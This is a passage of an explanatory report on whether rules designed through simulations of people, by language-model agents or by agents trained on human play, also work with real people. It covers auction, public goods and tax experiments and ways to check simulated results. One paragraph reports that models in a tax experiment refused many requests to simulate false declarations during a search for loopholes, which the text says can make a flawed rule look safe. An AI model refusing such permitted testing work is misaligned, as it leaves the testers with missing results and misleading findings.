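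## Do designs that win in simulation also win with real people?

Some do. Rules designed using agents trained to copy human players have beaten rival rules with new human players. Ready-made language models have a weaker record. Auction formats rank in roughly the same order with these models as with people, but in public goods games, a rule that works well with people looks useless or harmful when tested on several of the models. All of this evidence comes from games played for small sums. There appears to be no public record of a government adopting a rule because of tests on simulated people and then measuring how real people responded.

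### Auctions

The most detailed comparison for ready-made models concerns auctions. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had five language models bid in seven types of auction that economists have long tested on paid volunteers. The results here come from the paper's September 2026 update.

In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them. In a common-value auction, the item, such as an oil field, is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of its value. The most optimistic bidder tends to win and pay too much, which economists call the winner's curse. In an in-between case, bidders have private values that tend to be high or low together.

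For each auction, theory gives a best bid. In second-price and clock auctions, it is the bidder's full value. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so the best bid is lower. With three bidders, it is two-thirds of the value under standard assumptions. If $b$ is the actual bid and $b^*$ the theoretical one, the error is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{average of } |b - b^*|}{\text{average of } b^*}.$$

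If the theoretical bids average $20 and the actual bids differ from them by an average of $5, the error is 25%. A dash in the table means that a model produced eight or fewer usable bids.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 54.1% | 53.7% | 30.2% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% | 30.9% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 14.8% |
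| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 38.2% | 0.1% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 54.9% | 0.2% |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 53.1% | 1.4% |
| Clock, others' exits hidden | 5.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% | – | – | – |
| Clock, others' exits visible | 3.5% | 0.8% | – | 5.7% | – | – |

The human figures are estimates because published studies rarely include every bid. Shah and colleagues instead generated artificial bids to match summary statistics, such as the share of people who bid too much. They use these figures to compare formats, not to judge exact levels. Some of the human auctions had five or ten bidders, while the simulated ones had three.

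The size of the models' errors is a poor guide to the size of people's errors. No model's errors fell within the plausible human range in more than two of the five auction formats without a common value. The models also often err in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with private values, about 92% of the people who don't bid their value bid above it, but most of GPT-4o's errors and all of Gemini's were underbids. Only Claude's errors were mostly overbids.

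A simulation can lead to the wrong choice if it gets the size of people's errors right but the direction wrong. Suppose a city can sell a market stall for a fixed $92 or hold a second-price auction, and the two bidders who value the stall most value it at $100 and $90. If everyone bids 10% above value, the auction raises $99. If everyone bids 10% below, it raises $81. If simulated bidders underbid but real ones overbid, a city that relied on the simulation would choose the fixed price and raise $7 less than it would have from the auction.

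#### The order of the formats

The models did better at showing which formats are harder to play well. Shah and colleagues ranked the five formats without a common value by the size of the error and checked each pair. GPT-4o agreed with people on eight of the ten pairs, which gives a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of

$$\frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.60.$$

One of the two disagreements is between formats that people find about equally hard. Claude and Gemini had enough data for four formats, and each agreed with people on five of six pairs, a correlation of 0.67. But five formats are a small test, because a random ranking would agree with people on at least eight of ten pairs about 12% of the time.

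The individual contrasts are easier to interpret. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions, as people do. They also bid more accurately in a clock auction than in a sealed one wherever there was enough data. All five models had a worse winner's curse under first-price rules, as people do.

A model can play a game too well or too badly to stand in for people. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model, bid almost perfectly when values were private, so its tiny errors show little about what people find hard. In the clock auctions, it stated the best strategy at once and never went through the rising prices, so it produced no usable bids. Llama-3-8B made huge errors and ranked the three formats it completed in the opposite order from people. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well play too well to stand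 in for people, as GPT-5-mini did.

#### Two changes to the rules

Shah and colleagues then tried two changes that a designer might consider. The first only rewords the instructions. People bid more truthfully in a sealed second-price auction when the instructions describe the bid as the point at which they would drop out of a rising-price auction. With this wording, GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini had little room to improve, which could explain why the wording didn't help, but not why the error nearly doubled. Claude's improvement is also doubtful, because the share of its bids within 2% of its value fell from 28% to 7%.

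The second change is to how an online auction ends. eBay auctions had a fixed closing time, and many people waited until the last moment to bid. Early Amazon auctions extended automatically after a late bid, and last-minute bidding was much rarer. In simulated auctions with a fixed close, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. With automatic extensions, this happened in only 2 of 30.

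The simulation matched the human result on the better-known comparison, but both human results were published before GPT-4o's release and may have been in the models' training data. A designer testing a new closing rule would have no published results for the models to draw on. However, the GPT-4o experiments cost less than $400, compared with roughly $15,000 for a similar human study.

### Simpler instructions

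*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested more changes of this kind on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, although it aimed to help AI agents make better decisions, not to simulate people. In a sealed second-price auction, the models bid on average $0.50 to $5.30 below their value. In a clock auction, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20.

The second setting was school admissions. Students rank schools, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice. Ranking schools honestly is always best, but the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Adding an explanation that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" cut that share to 0.2%. Laying out what happens after each acceptance or rejection cut it to 1.7%. Prompts to plan ahead or to think about other participants'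 beliefs made play worse overall.

No families took part in the experiment, so it didn't test how they would respond if a school district added the sentence about rejections to its application form. The human evidence comes from earlier studies and covers only some of the changes. It supports the clock auction, but describing the second-price auction as a menu of prices had no reliable effect on people's bids. A similar description had no detectable effect on the models either, so in this case the simulation would have kept a designer from expecting too much.

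Zhu and colleagues chose models that still make mistakes, because stronger ones already play almost truthfully. This is a problem for anyone who tests a form on the newest model. If simulated parents understand the old form perfectly, a clearer one can't improve their answers, and the district may conclude that the new form isn't worth printing.

### Public goods games

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, used GPT-4o-mini agents to repeat three changes that researchers had already tried on people in public goods games. They changed the name of the game, made contributions public, and gave players unequal amounts of money. The table adds a fourth change from Teo, whose models also played a version in which players could pay to punish one another.

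| Change | Effect on people | Effect on simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| "Teamwork Game" instead of "Taxation Game" | Contributions of 60% instead of 40% | Above 60% instead of below 40% |
| Contributions made public | Up 6 percentage points | Up 25 percentage points |
| Others receive less money than a player with $80 | That player gives less | That player gives 44% instead of 63% |
| Players can punish one another | Up about 12 tokens in the last round | Down 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in the last round |

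The first three changes moved both groups in the same direction, but the simulation exaggerated the effect of publicity about fourfold. An error that large can affect whether publicity is worth its cost. Suppose each household in a residents' association can give up to $100, and publishing the contributions costs $10 per household. The simulated rise of 25 percentage points would bring in $25 per household, but the real rise of 6 points would bring in only $6.

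Part of the exaggeration may come from how the researchers set up the simulation. In the public games, players announced their contributions one after another in a shared room, so later players could respond to earlier ones. The human figure comes from a review of 71 studies, which did not necessarily work this way. The sample was also small, at five simulated games with publicity and five without.

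To rule out that the model was repeating published findings, Sreedhar and colleagues also tried a combination they had not seen in any earlier study. In a five-round game, simulated players lowered their contributions from 75% to 55% when it was called the "Teamwork Game" and raised them from 30% to 45% when it was called the "Taxation Game". The name mattered less over time, as such cues do for people in some competitive games. But no people played this version, so the result shows that the model's answer was plausible but doesn't establish that it was correct.

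#### Punishment reverses the ranking

Punishment is the clearest case in which a simulation ranks the rules wrongly. An institution that lets members fine free riders beats one without fines by a wide margin among people, but it lost slightly at every model size Teo tested. Bin Tareaf saw a similar reversal in some of the models in SILICA. Teo also found almost no link between how much an agent was punished in one round and how much it punished others in the next, so the agents weren't retaliating.

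The result depends on what players can do besides punish one another. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, where players could also reward one another, the most cooperative ordinary models moved almost entirely into the group with sanctions, as people did. A tester would have correctly concluded that people prefer this institution and do well under it. But the models relied on rewards where people relied on punishment, so the tester could no longer trust the simulation after dropping the rewards to save money.

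#### Late homework and shopping carts

Sreedhar and colleagues also simulated two everyday situations in which agents could do more than choose a number. In one, a teacher tried different policies on late homework. Simulated students began to cheat when deadlines were strict and assignments were hard, but only after the researchers gave them a private room to talk in. In the other, simulated shoppers decided whether to return their carts. They left the carts in the parking lot only when the shoppers' descriptions made clear what they would lose by taking the time to return them.

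In these examples, the results depended heavily on the tester's design. Without the private room, the strict policy would have looked free of cheating. Sreedhar and colleagues could compare their results only with anecdotes about real students and shoppers, so the study doesn't show whether the simulation would pick the right homework policy.

### A climate game with three people

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) has very little human evidence, though it sounds like a direct test of a policy question. In the game it describes, three companies decide over ten simulated decades how much of their capital to spend on slowing climate change. The spending lowers the risk of disasters for everyone, so each company would prefer the others to pay. Five investors then decide which companies to fund.

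Companies played by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini spent far more than agents trained only to maximize their own profit, and more than a central planner who maximized the companies' total profit. Human players also overspent, so they resembled the language models more than the profit-maximizers. But only three people played, and they played once, with investors whose behavior the researchers copied from a simulation.

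The researchers tried three changes on the models. Spending fell when they removed all mention of the climate, and also when they gave companies a table of costs and benefits. It fell sharply when they let companies talk to one another, because the companies began to agree on low spending, and one proposed that they all spend nothing. The human players were tested with none of these changes, so the study compares models and people under only one set of rules and can't show whether any change would move both in the same direction. A regulator who took the result as a warning against industry meetings would be relying on evidence from the models alone.

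### The AI Economist

The remaining experiments don't use language models. The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) were neural networks that learned by trial and error to earn as much as possible for as little effort as possible. They collected wood and stone, traded, and built houses for money. Another network learned to set income taxes, with the aim of making the economy both productive and equal. Neither the workers nor the tax-setting network used human data.

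Unlike the workers in the LLM Economist, these agents found a way to avoid some tax, by alternating between periods of high and low income. On a combined measure of equality and productivity, the AI's tax policy still scored 16% higher than one based on Saez's formula.

Zheng and colleagues then recruited Americans online to play a simplified version for real money. Groups of four played five-minute games under no taxes, US federal rates, the Saez rates and a schedule from the AI, in random order. The researchers removed trading because they couldn't design a usable interface for it. They also divided the income thresholds of the tax brackets by three because people produced less than the agents had.

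On the combined measure, the AI's schedule did about as well with people as the Saez and federal rates, and was clearly better only than no taxes. In a second batch of games, it beat all three alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players. The 16% advantage has not been tested on people, because it came from a policy that changed the tax rates from one period to the next, while the human players faced a single fixed schedule.

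Some people also blocked others' access to resources or trapped them in corners, which the agents had never done. This made output vary widely between games. The researchers dropped 14 of 125 games because total output was very low. They meant to remove players with connection problems, but the cutoff could also have removed games in which hostile players ruined the economy.

The tax schedule thus performed adequately with real people, even though the simulation had predicted their behavior badly. That is encouraging, but a schedule can do so in a new population without being the best one for it, and the experiment compared only four schedules.

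### Agents trained on human play

A more reliable approach is to record people playing a game and train agents to copy them. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) used this approach to design a rule for sharing money. In its public goods game, one player may start with more coins than the other three, and the pot need not be divided equally.

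The researchers collected about 4,000 records of people playing the game and trained neural networks to contribute and vote as those people did. They then had an AI system search for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players. They tested this rule on new people, added the new data to the training set, and repeated the process.

People then voted between the AI's rule and each of three standard rules, after playing under both. To see how the standard rules differ, suppose the rich player has 10 coins and gives 5, while the other three have 4 coins each and give them all. With a multiplier of 1.6, the pot grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

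| Standard rule | Rich player receives | Each poorer player receives | Votes for the AI's rule against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 6.4 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins given | 3.9 | 7.8 | 54.5% |

The AI's rule won all three contests. Before the votes, the virtual players had also correctly identified the third standard rule as its strongest competitor. The AI's rule resembles that one, but pays almost nothing to players who give less than about half of their coins. When starting wealth was most unequal, the AI's rule lost its lead over the third rule, winning 47.4% of the votes, which is too close to half to show a real difference.

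To test whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues designed a second rule in the same way, but on virtual players who maximized their own earnings. When players started with unequal wealth, this rule mostly paid the three poorer players. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule designed on humanlike players. With equal starting wealth, the two rules did about equally well. This is direct evidence against designing every rule for selfish people, because that assumption produced a worse rule when wealth was unequal.

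#### Sharing a resource that can run out

Three years later, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a harder problem in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. In their game, a manager hands out money from a shared pool to four players. Each player decides how much to return, and the returned money grows by 40%, although the pool cannot exceed its starting size of 200. If the players keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends.

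The simple rules in the experiment mix two ways of dividing the pool. If $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what player $i$ returned in the last round, that player receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\text{total returned}}.$$

With $w = 1$, everyone gets the same, so players earn more by free riding. With $w = 0$, players receive money in proportion to what they returned, so anyone who returns nothing gets nothing and can never rejoin. The researchers recorded several hundred groups playing under different values of $w$, trained virtual players to imitate them, and had an AI system design a rule to maximize the virtual players' total earnings. Then 40 new groups of people played under each rule.

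| Rule | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Games that did so with all four players active |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ($w = 1$) | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed ($w = 0.5$) | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional ($w = 0$) | 60% | 0% |
| Designed by the AI | 65% | About 36% |

Players earned about 150% more under the AI's rule than under the best simple rule, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional rule. The AI cut off people who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. The virtual players' total earnings and inequality closely matched those of real people under all four rules.

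The next experiment was a stricter test, because it involved a rule that was in none of the virtual players' training data. The researchers wanted something simpler that they could explain to players, so they let $w$ depend on the size of the pool:

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

When the pool is full, everyone gets an equal share. At 190, $w$ is about 0.32, and at 180 it is only 0.10, so until the pool has almost recovered, the rule rewards those who return money. In simulations with the virtual players, this rule did about as well as the AI's, and with new human players there was no clear difference in earnings between the two.

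In a further experiment, players earned somewhat more under an updated AI rule than under the simple one, but they preferred the simple rule and considered it fairer and easier to understand. The AI's training had rewarded only earnings, not fairness or clarity. The comparison wasn't quite even, because the researchers explained to players how the simple rule worked but told them only what the AI's rule was meant to achieve.

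These two lines of work are the best evidence that a design can win in simulation and then win with people. They also had advantages that a government rarely has. The virtual players learned from thousands of people playing the same game, and the new rules changed only how the money was divided. To do the same for the hardship grant, the welfare agency would need records of how real claimants behaved under many different levels of checking, including who lied, and with those records it would already know a good deal about which scheme to choose.

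### Policies in the real world

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes the published case closest to real use, in which researchers and emergency planners at a single institution developed simulations together. The planners cared less about whether the simulated people moved exactly as real ones would than about whether the results could justify changing training, staffing, messages or buildings. Even a wrong simulation could be useful, because it led planners to point out things they knew but had never written down.

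The planners came to trust simulations of unusual events after seeing the method work on ordinary ones they could check. This is understandable, since nobody can stage a disaster to test a model, but it is risky because a model that matches people in one situation may not match them in another. In SILICA, most models matched people in the first round of a public goods game, but none did in the last. The study of emergency planning shows that officials can find simulations useful, but it doesn't show that the resulting decisions were better, because it doesn't report how any change performed in a real emergency.

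If the welfare agency adopted the light scheme and later found that it had cost $15,000 per 1,000 claims, it would know that its $9,000 forecast was wrong, but not what the strict scheme would have cost in practice.

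## How should a simulated result be checked before a policy relies on it?

An agency may never find out that it chose the wrong rule, so it has to catch most mistakes before the rule takes effect. The quickest checks take an afternoon on a computer. They can show that a simulated result is fragile, but only data from real people can show that it is right. It still makes sense to run them first, because a rule that fails them doesn't need an expensive trial.

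### A dry run

Researchers can use a simulated population to check a policy's forms before using it to test the policy itself. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, describe how researchers have a language model fill in a questionnaire many times, which reveals ambiguous wording and combinations of answers that leave respondents unable to continue. For example, if a grant form requires claimants to name an employer before they can continue, self-employed claimants will get stuck, whether real or simulated.

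Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, built software for such rehearsals. It turns the description of a published study into a program, flags missing or contradictory details, and runs the program on simulated participants. Twelve social scientists tried it on studies they knew and reviewed 98 flagged problems. They thought it useful for preparing a study but stressed that simulated results can't replace evidence from people.

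A dry run can find faults such as a broken form even if the simulated people are unrealistic, because the form would fail for anyone who used it. It doesn't measure how many people will comply.

### A comparison with known human behavior

The tester can next run the same simulated population on a task for which human results exist, such as a public goods game. The comparison should cover whatever the policy depends on, which may be the spread of results as well as the average. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked the spread, and most of those that did found too little variation.

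Passing such a comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) use the term "heuristic" validation for trusting a simulation in one setting because it matched people in a related one. They consider this good enough for exploring ideas, but not for confirming them.

Simulations often find effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a project that used language models to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced a statistically significant effect in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose an agency tests 20 reminder letters, of which 5 really work. At the highest rates, about 16 letters would appear to work in the simulation, and about 12 of those would be useless.

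A model may also have memorized the human result, so a failed comparison is more informative than a successful one. If a simulated population can't reproduce how people play a well-known game, there is little reason to trust its response to a new rule. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people, only one of which tested predictions on new scenarios.

### Other models, other wordings

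Every simulation involves choices that a reasonable person could have made differently, such as the model, the wording of the persona and the amount of randomness in the answers. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much these choices affect the results. 85 real people had completed two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans. Their two scores had a correlation of 0.26. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, and the usable versions gave correlations from −0.40 to 0.78.

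The closest version came within 0.02 of the human figure. When Cummins changed only the randomness setting, raising it from 1 to 1.5, the correlation went from 0.24 to −0.18.

Part of the problem is that 85 people are too few to establish the human correlation precisely. When Cummins split them into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulations' typical error was hardly larger, at 0.26. But the small human sample can't explain why the simulations disagreed with one another. Random variation in the models' answers can't explain it either, because the versions with the randomness set to zero covered the same range.

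Cummins also repeated part of Argyle and colleagues' early study of simulated voters, using 500 of the original respondents, to test how well simulations reproduce the pattern of associations between traits such as age, ideology and party. The original simulation's pattern had a correlation of 0.72 with the human one. Correlations for Cummins's alternative simulations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

This freedom lets people find the result they want, even without meaning to. Suppose 20 defensible versions of the grant simulation predict between 10 and 150 false claims per 1,000, and 12 of them fall below the threshold of 75. An official who likes the light scheme can present a real result of 20 false claims per 1,000, and an opponent can present an equally real result of 120.

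The remedy is for the agency to write down, before running anything, which models and wordings it will use, which outcome it will measure and what result would change its decision. It then reports all 20 versions. Cummins recommends this, along with registering the plan publicly where possible.

The light scheme was cheaper in 12 of the 20 versions, but that doesn't mean it has a 60% chance of being cheaper, because the versions aren't independent. Many of the models learned from similar text and went through similar training, so even if all 20 versions agree, they may share the same error. Disagreement is easier to interpret because it shows that the result depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the policy.

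The agency should also record the exact model version and repeat the test shortly before the decision because, as Rothschild and colleagues point out, developers update models without notice. Newer models were no more accurate than older ones in Cummins's tests, so switching to the newest model does not solve the problem. Those tests covered only survey answers, but SILICA showed that small changes, such as changing the order of two actions, can affect results in games too.

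### Adding people who behave badly

A population stress test adds free riders, liars or erratic people until the preferred rule changes. The agency then reports the share at which this happens. Take the residents' association from the earlier example. If a share $s$ of households are free riders and the rest are conditional cooperators who start at $50, the ten-month total per household is

$$50 \times \left[(1-s) + (1-s)^2 + \dots + (1-s)^{10}\right].$$

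The alternative is a compulsory fee that raises $300.

| Free riders | Voluntary contributions | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | Voluntary |
| 5% | $381 | Voluntary |
| 10% | $293 | Fee |
| 25% | $142 | Fee |

The fee becomes the better rule once about 9.5% of households are free riders. In the Zurich experiment, about 30% of the students were free riders, so the association has good reason to choose the fee, even though it doesn't know the exact share among its own residents. The main advantage of a stress test is that people only have to judge whether the share of free riders is likely to exceed a certain number, which is easier than estimating the share itself.

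For the hardship grant, the corresponding number is 7.5% false claims, compared with 2% in the simulation. Judging whether that margin is large enough requires evidence about real claimants.

Each kind of bad behavior needs its own test, because one kind can hide the effect of another. Suppose a quarter of the association's households are free riders, and a fifth, replacing conditional cooperators, are erratic and give a random amount between $0 and $100 each month. The ten-month total rises from $142 to $256, because the erratic households go on giving an average of $50 after the cooperators have cut back. A tester who added only erratic households would make the voluntary scheme look safer.

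Experimental evidence also suggests that adding random agents does not fix an unrealistic population. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made a fifth of the players in their network game choose at random. On the grid with fixed neighbors, the correlation between simulated and human changes from round to round rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The effect on individual differences was inconsistent. The average gap between simulated and human cooperation rates fell from 13.6 to 9.5 percentage points on the grid with changing neighbors, but rose slightly, from 9.1 to 9.5 points, in the network where players had unequal numbers of fixed neighbors. The researchers warn against treating the random players as a correction.

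A stress test covers only the behavior that the tester thought of. Scripted liars also lie under every rule, whereas a real claimant may lie under a lenient one and tell the truth under a strict one. The tester should therefore vary the share of liars separately for each rule.

### Searching for ways to abuse the rule

In the checks so far, the tester has chosen how people misbehave. A search for abuse instead tells the agents to profit from the rule as much as possible and lets them find out how. The agents need every action that real people would have, whereas the workers in the LLM Economist could not hide income. For the grant, these actions include understating income, applying twice, splitting one household into two and telling others what worked.

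*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* presents a prototype for corporate tax. Its developers, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, turned a selection of real tax and company laws into formal rules. An ordinary search program then generates many legal ways for a multinational to organize the same business in the same countries, and calculates the profit after tax for each. The language model only translates plain descriptions into formal rules, sometimes incorrectly.

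If the law had no loopholes, these plans should all earn about the same, because they differ only on paper. But when the researchers ranked them by profit, the plans fell into groups with sharp drops in profit between them. The program then checks which legal provisions appear unusually often in the most profitable group. In the test, these included two provisions of Dutch law that were part of a famous avoidance scheme companies used from about 2000 to 2020. Since the developers knew the scheme and had included the laws behind it, the test doesn't show that the program would find a loophole nobody has noticed.

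The same method could work for a benefit. Suppose a program generates 1,000 truthful applications for the hardship grant, all for the same family. They should all get the same decision. If 960 are rejected and 40 are approved, and nearly all of the 40 use a clause that lets claimants choose which month's income counts, the agency knows which clause to rewrite.

A language model that refuses to cheat can make a flawed rule look safe. In Köbis and colleagues' tax experiment, models carried out only about 60% of the requests to declare no income. Testers should count a refusal as a missing result, because it reflects the model's training rather than the rule. Testing with several models, or with an ordinary search program, reduces the problem.

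A search for abuse can show that a loophole exists, but not how many people would use it. A trick that takes ten hours and gains $5 may never matter, while one that gains $200 and can be explained in a text message probably will.

### A calibration sample of real people

The next step is to test the rule on some real people and compare their behavior with that of their simulated counterparts. Hullman and colleagues explain why this is necessary by setting out two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones without correction.

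The first condition is no leakage, meaning that the test material and similar scenarios were absent from the model's training data. Otherwise the model may do well on the test because the answers were in that data, and then do worse on the new policy. Developers of the largest commercial models typically don't publish their training data, so a tester may be unable to check for leakage, but can avoid it by using only material newer than the model.

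The second condition is that the model's errors don't distort the quantity the tester wants to measure. High accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Suppose 50 of 900 employees and 50 of 100 self-employed people evade a tax, and a model predicts that everyone pays. The model is right about 90% of people, but it predicts no difference between the groups, when about 6% of employees and 50% of the self-employed evade. Hullman and colleagues consider this condition very hard to establish, and anyone who could establish it would no longer need the simulation.

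They therefore recommend statistical calibration, which uses a human sample to measure the model's error and correct for it. One well-known method is prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

$$\bar{Y} - \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{f}_{\text{population}}).$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average result for the real people, $\bar{f}_{\text{sample}}$ is what the model predicts for those same people, and $\bar{f}_{\text{population}}$ is what it predicts for the large simulated population. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the predictions count.

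Suppose 92% of 10,000 simulated people comply with a rule. The agency applies the rule to 200 real people, of whom 74% comply, while the model predicts 91% for these 200. With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected estimate is

$$74\% - (91\% - 92\%) = 75\%.$$

The model's predicted compliance rate is one point lower for the 200 than for the whole population, so the correction raises the human result by one point. The model's prediction for the 200 was 17 points too high, and subtracting 17 points from 92% gives the same answer, 75%.

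The table shows the 95% margin of error for each estimate, which reflects only chance variation from random sampling.

| Estimate | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 simulated people alone | 92% | ±0.5 points |
| 200 real people alone | 74% | ±6.1 points |
| Corrected, if the model predicted everyone who complied correctly | 75% | ±5.2 points |
| Corrected, if the predictions are unrelated to who complied | 75% | ±7.3 points |

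The simulation alone gives by far the most precise estimate, but it is also by far the least accurate. After the correction, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 200 real people, so simulating a million people instead of 10,000 would barely reduce it. If the predictions are useless, giving them full weight makes the estimate less precise than using the human sample alone. In practice, analysts choose the weight, $\lambda$, from the data. If the predictions were useless, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the estimate would return to 74%.

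Actual gains have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined data were at most as informative as 11,275 human decisions. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, applied the method to two large social surveys with 100 human responses and increased the effective sample size by up to 14%. For a sample of 200, that is like having up to 28 more people, which saves up to $280 if each participant costs $10.

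*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) proposes a related measure, the equivalent sample size, which is the amount of human data a conventional algorithm needs to predict as well as the language model. Peng and colleagues' figure of about 180 people for their digital twins is this kind of measure.

A calibration sample is therefore useful mainly because it exposes a large error. The agency would have believed the 92% figure if it hadn't sampled the 200 people, and once it had their results, it could almost ignore the simulation.

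The correction works only if the 200 people resemble the population, or if the analyst can adjust for the differences. If dishonest people decline to take part, both the 74% and the corrected 75% are too high. The agency also has to observe what the 200 do instead of asking what they would do, and the model must not have been trained on their data.

#### Choosing the setup with human data

If an agency also uses human data to choose the best version of its simulation, it needs one sample for choosing and another for checking. Cummins tested this by splitting the 85 people in half. The version that best matched the correlation in the first half was off by only 0.003 there, but by 0.38 in the second half. With the 500 voters, the best version did almost as well on the second half as on the first (0.80 compared with 0.88). A small sample can therefore make a simulation look well calibrated when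 it has only matched that sample's peculiarities.

#### Why the correction may fail for a new rule

Comparing the model's prediction with what the 200 people did measures its error only under the rule they faced, and the error may be different under another rule. Suppose staff checked every payslip under that rule, and the agency wants to know what would happen without checks. The model predicts that 90% would comply. Subtracting the 17-point error measured under the first rule gives 73%. But if many of the 200 complied because of the checks, the real figure could be 40%. The agency can't tell from its data which figure is right, because none of the 200 faced the rule without checks.

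A correction measured under one set of conditions can fail badly under another, as an experiment by Gao and Raffo shows. With fixed partners, people cooperated 56% of the time and the model Qwen cooperated in every round, so a tester would subtract 44 percentage points from Qwen's rate. Qwen also cooperated in every round when partners changed, even though its instructions described the change. The same correction would therefore predict 56% again, but people cooperated only 28.5% of the time.

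Hullman and colleagues describe a partial solution. The tester lists all the rules under consideration, picks some at random and tests those on real people. Suppose an agency is considering 60 versions of a benefit scheme, combining five rates of checking, four fines and three forms. If it tests a random 15 of them on real people, it can estimate how accurate the model is across all 60. But it can't tell which of the other 45 predictions are wrong, and the estimate doesn't cover rules outside the list.

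Machine learning models are usually tested on unseen cases that resemble the ones they were trained on. Liang (2025) argues in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that a model with moderate accuracy in many settings can be more useful than one with high accuracy in only one, because policymakers can apply what they learned in one place to another. For a new rule, the agency should therefore prefer a simulation that predicted several past rule changes fairly well over one that matches current behavior perfectly.

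### Trials of the rule itself

If the correction doesn't carry over, the agency has to test the new rule on real people. The simulation can help it decide which rules to test first. In four experiments that Hullman and colleagues cite, simulations predicted the direction of 10 of 12 effects, and the two misses were among the smaller effects. The agency should also test one or two rules that it would have rejected based on the simulation. Otherwise it would never discover a mistake like the one in the public goods games, where the simulation results counted against a punishment rule that works well with people.

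The cheapest trial with real people is an experiment in which volunteers play a simplified version of the policy for real money, under randomly assigned rules. This can reveal that the simulation ranked the rules wrongly. But it can't test behavior that depends on large sums or the risk of prosecution, or show who would apply for a real grant.

A pilot fills some of these gaps. Suppose the welfare agency opens the light scheme in a few randomly chosen towns, pays the claims as usual and then fully checks a random 1,000 of them. If 50 are false, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14, so the true rate is very likely below 75, which would make the light scheme cheaper. If 70 are false, the rate could be from 54 to 86, and the agency can't tell which scheme is cheaper. But a wrong choice would then cost little, since even at 86 false claims the light scheme costs only $2,200 more per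 1,000 claims than the strict one.

The pilot has to resemble normal operation. If claimants hear that staff will check their papers later, more of them will tell the truth. A short pilot also can't show what happens once people have learned to exploit the rule.

The agency therefore needs to keep checking after the launch. Suppose it receives 50,000 claims a year and fully checks a random 1,000 of them. This costs $20,000, or 40 cents per claim, while the light scheme saves $11 per claim as long as only 2% are false. If fraud doubles every year, the agency would find about 20 false claims in the first year's sample and about 40 in the second. Such an increase is unlikely to be due to chance, and the agency would see it a year before the rate passed 75 in 1,000.

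A warning is useful only if the agency can still change or withdraw the rule. The agency can decide in advance what threshold would trigger withdrawal, give the rule an expiry date, and keep enough trained staff to bring back the strict checks. Long contracts make changing or withdrawing a rule harder, as the British probation reform showed.

A rule can have effects that last after it is abolished. When day-care centers in Haifa fined parents for picking up their children late, parents came late more often, and they continued to do so after the centers abolished the fine. This is a reason to try a new rule in a few places first, even if it would be easy to withdraw.

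### Professional guidance

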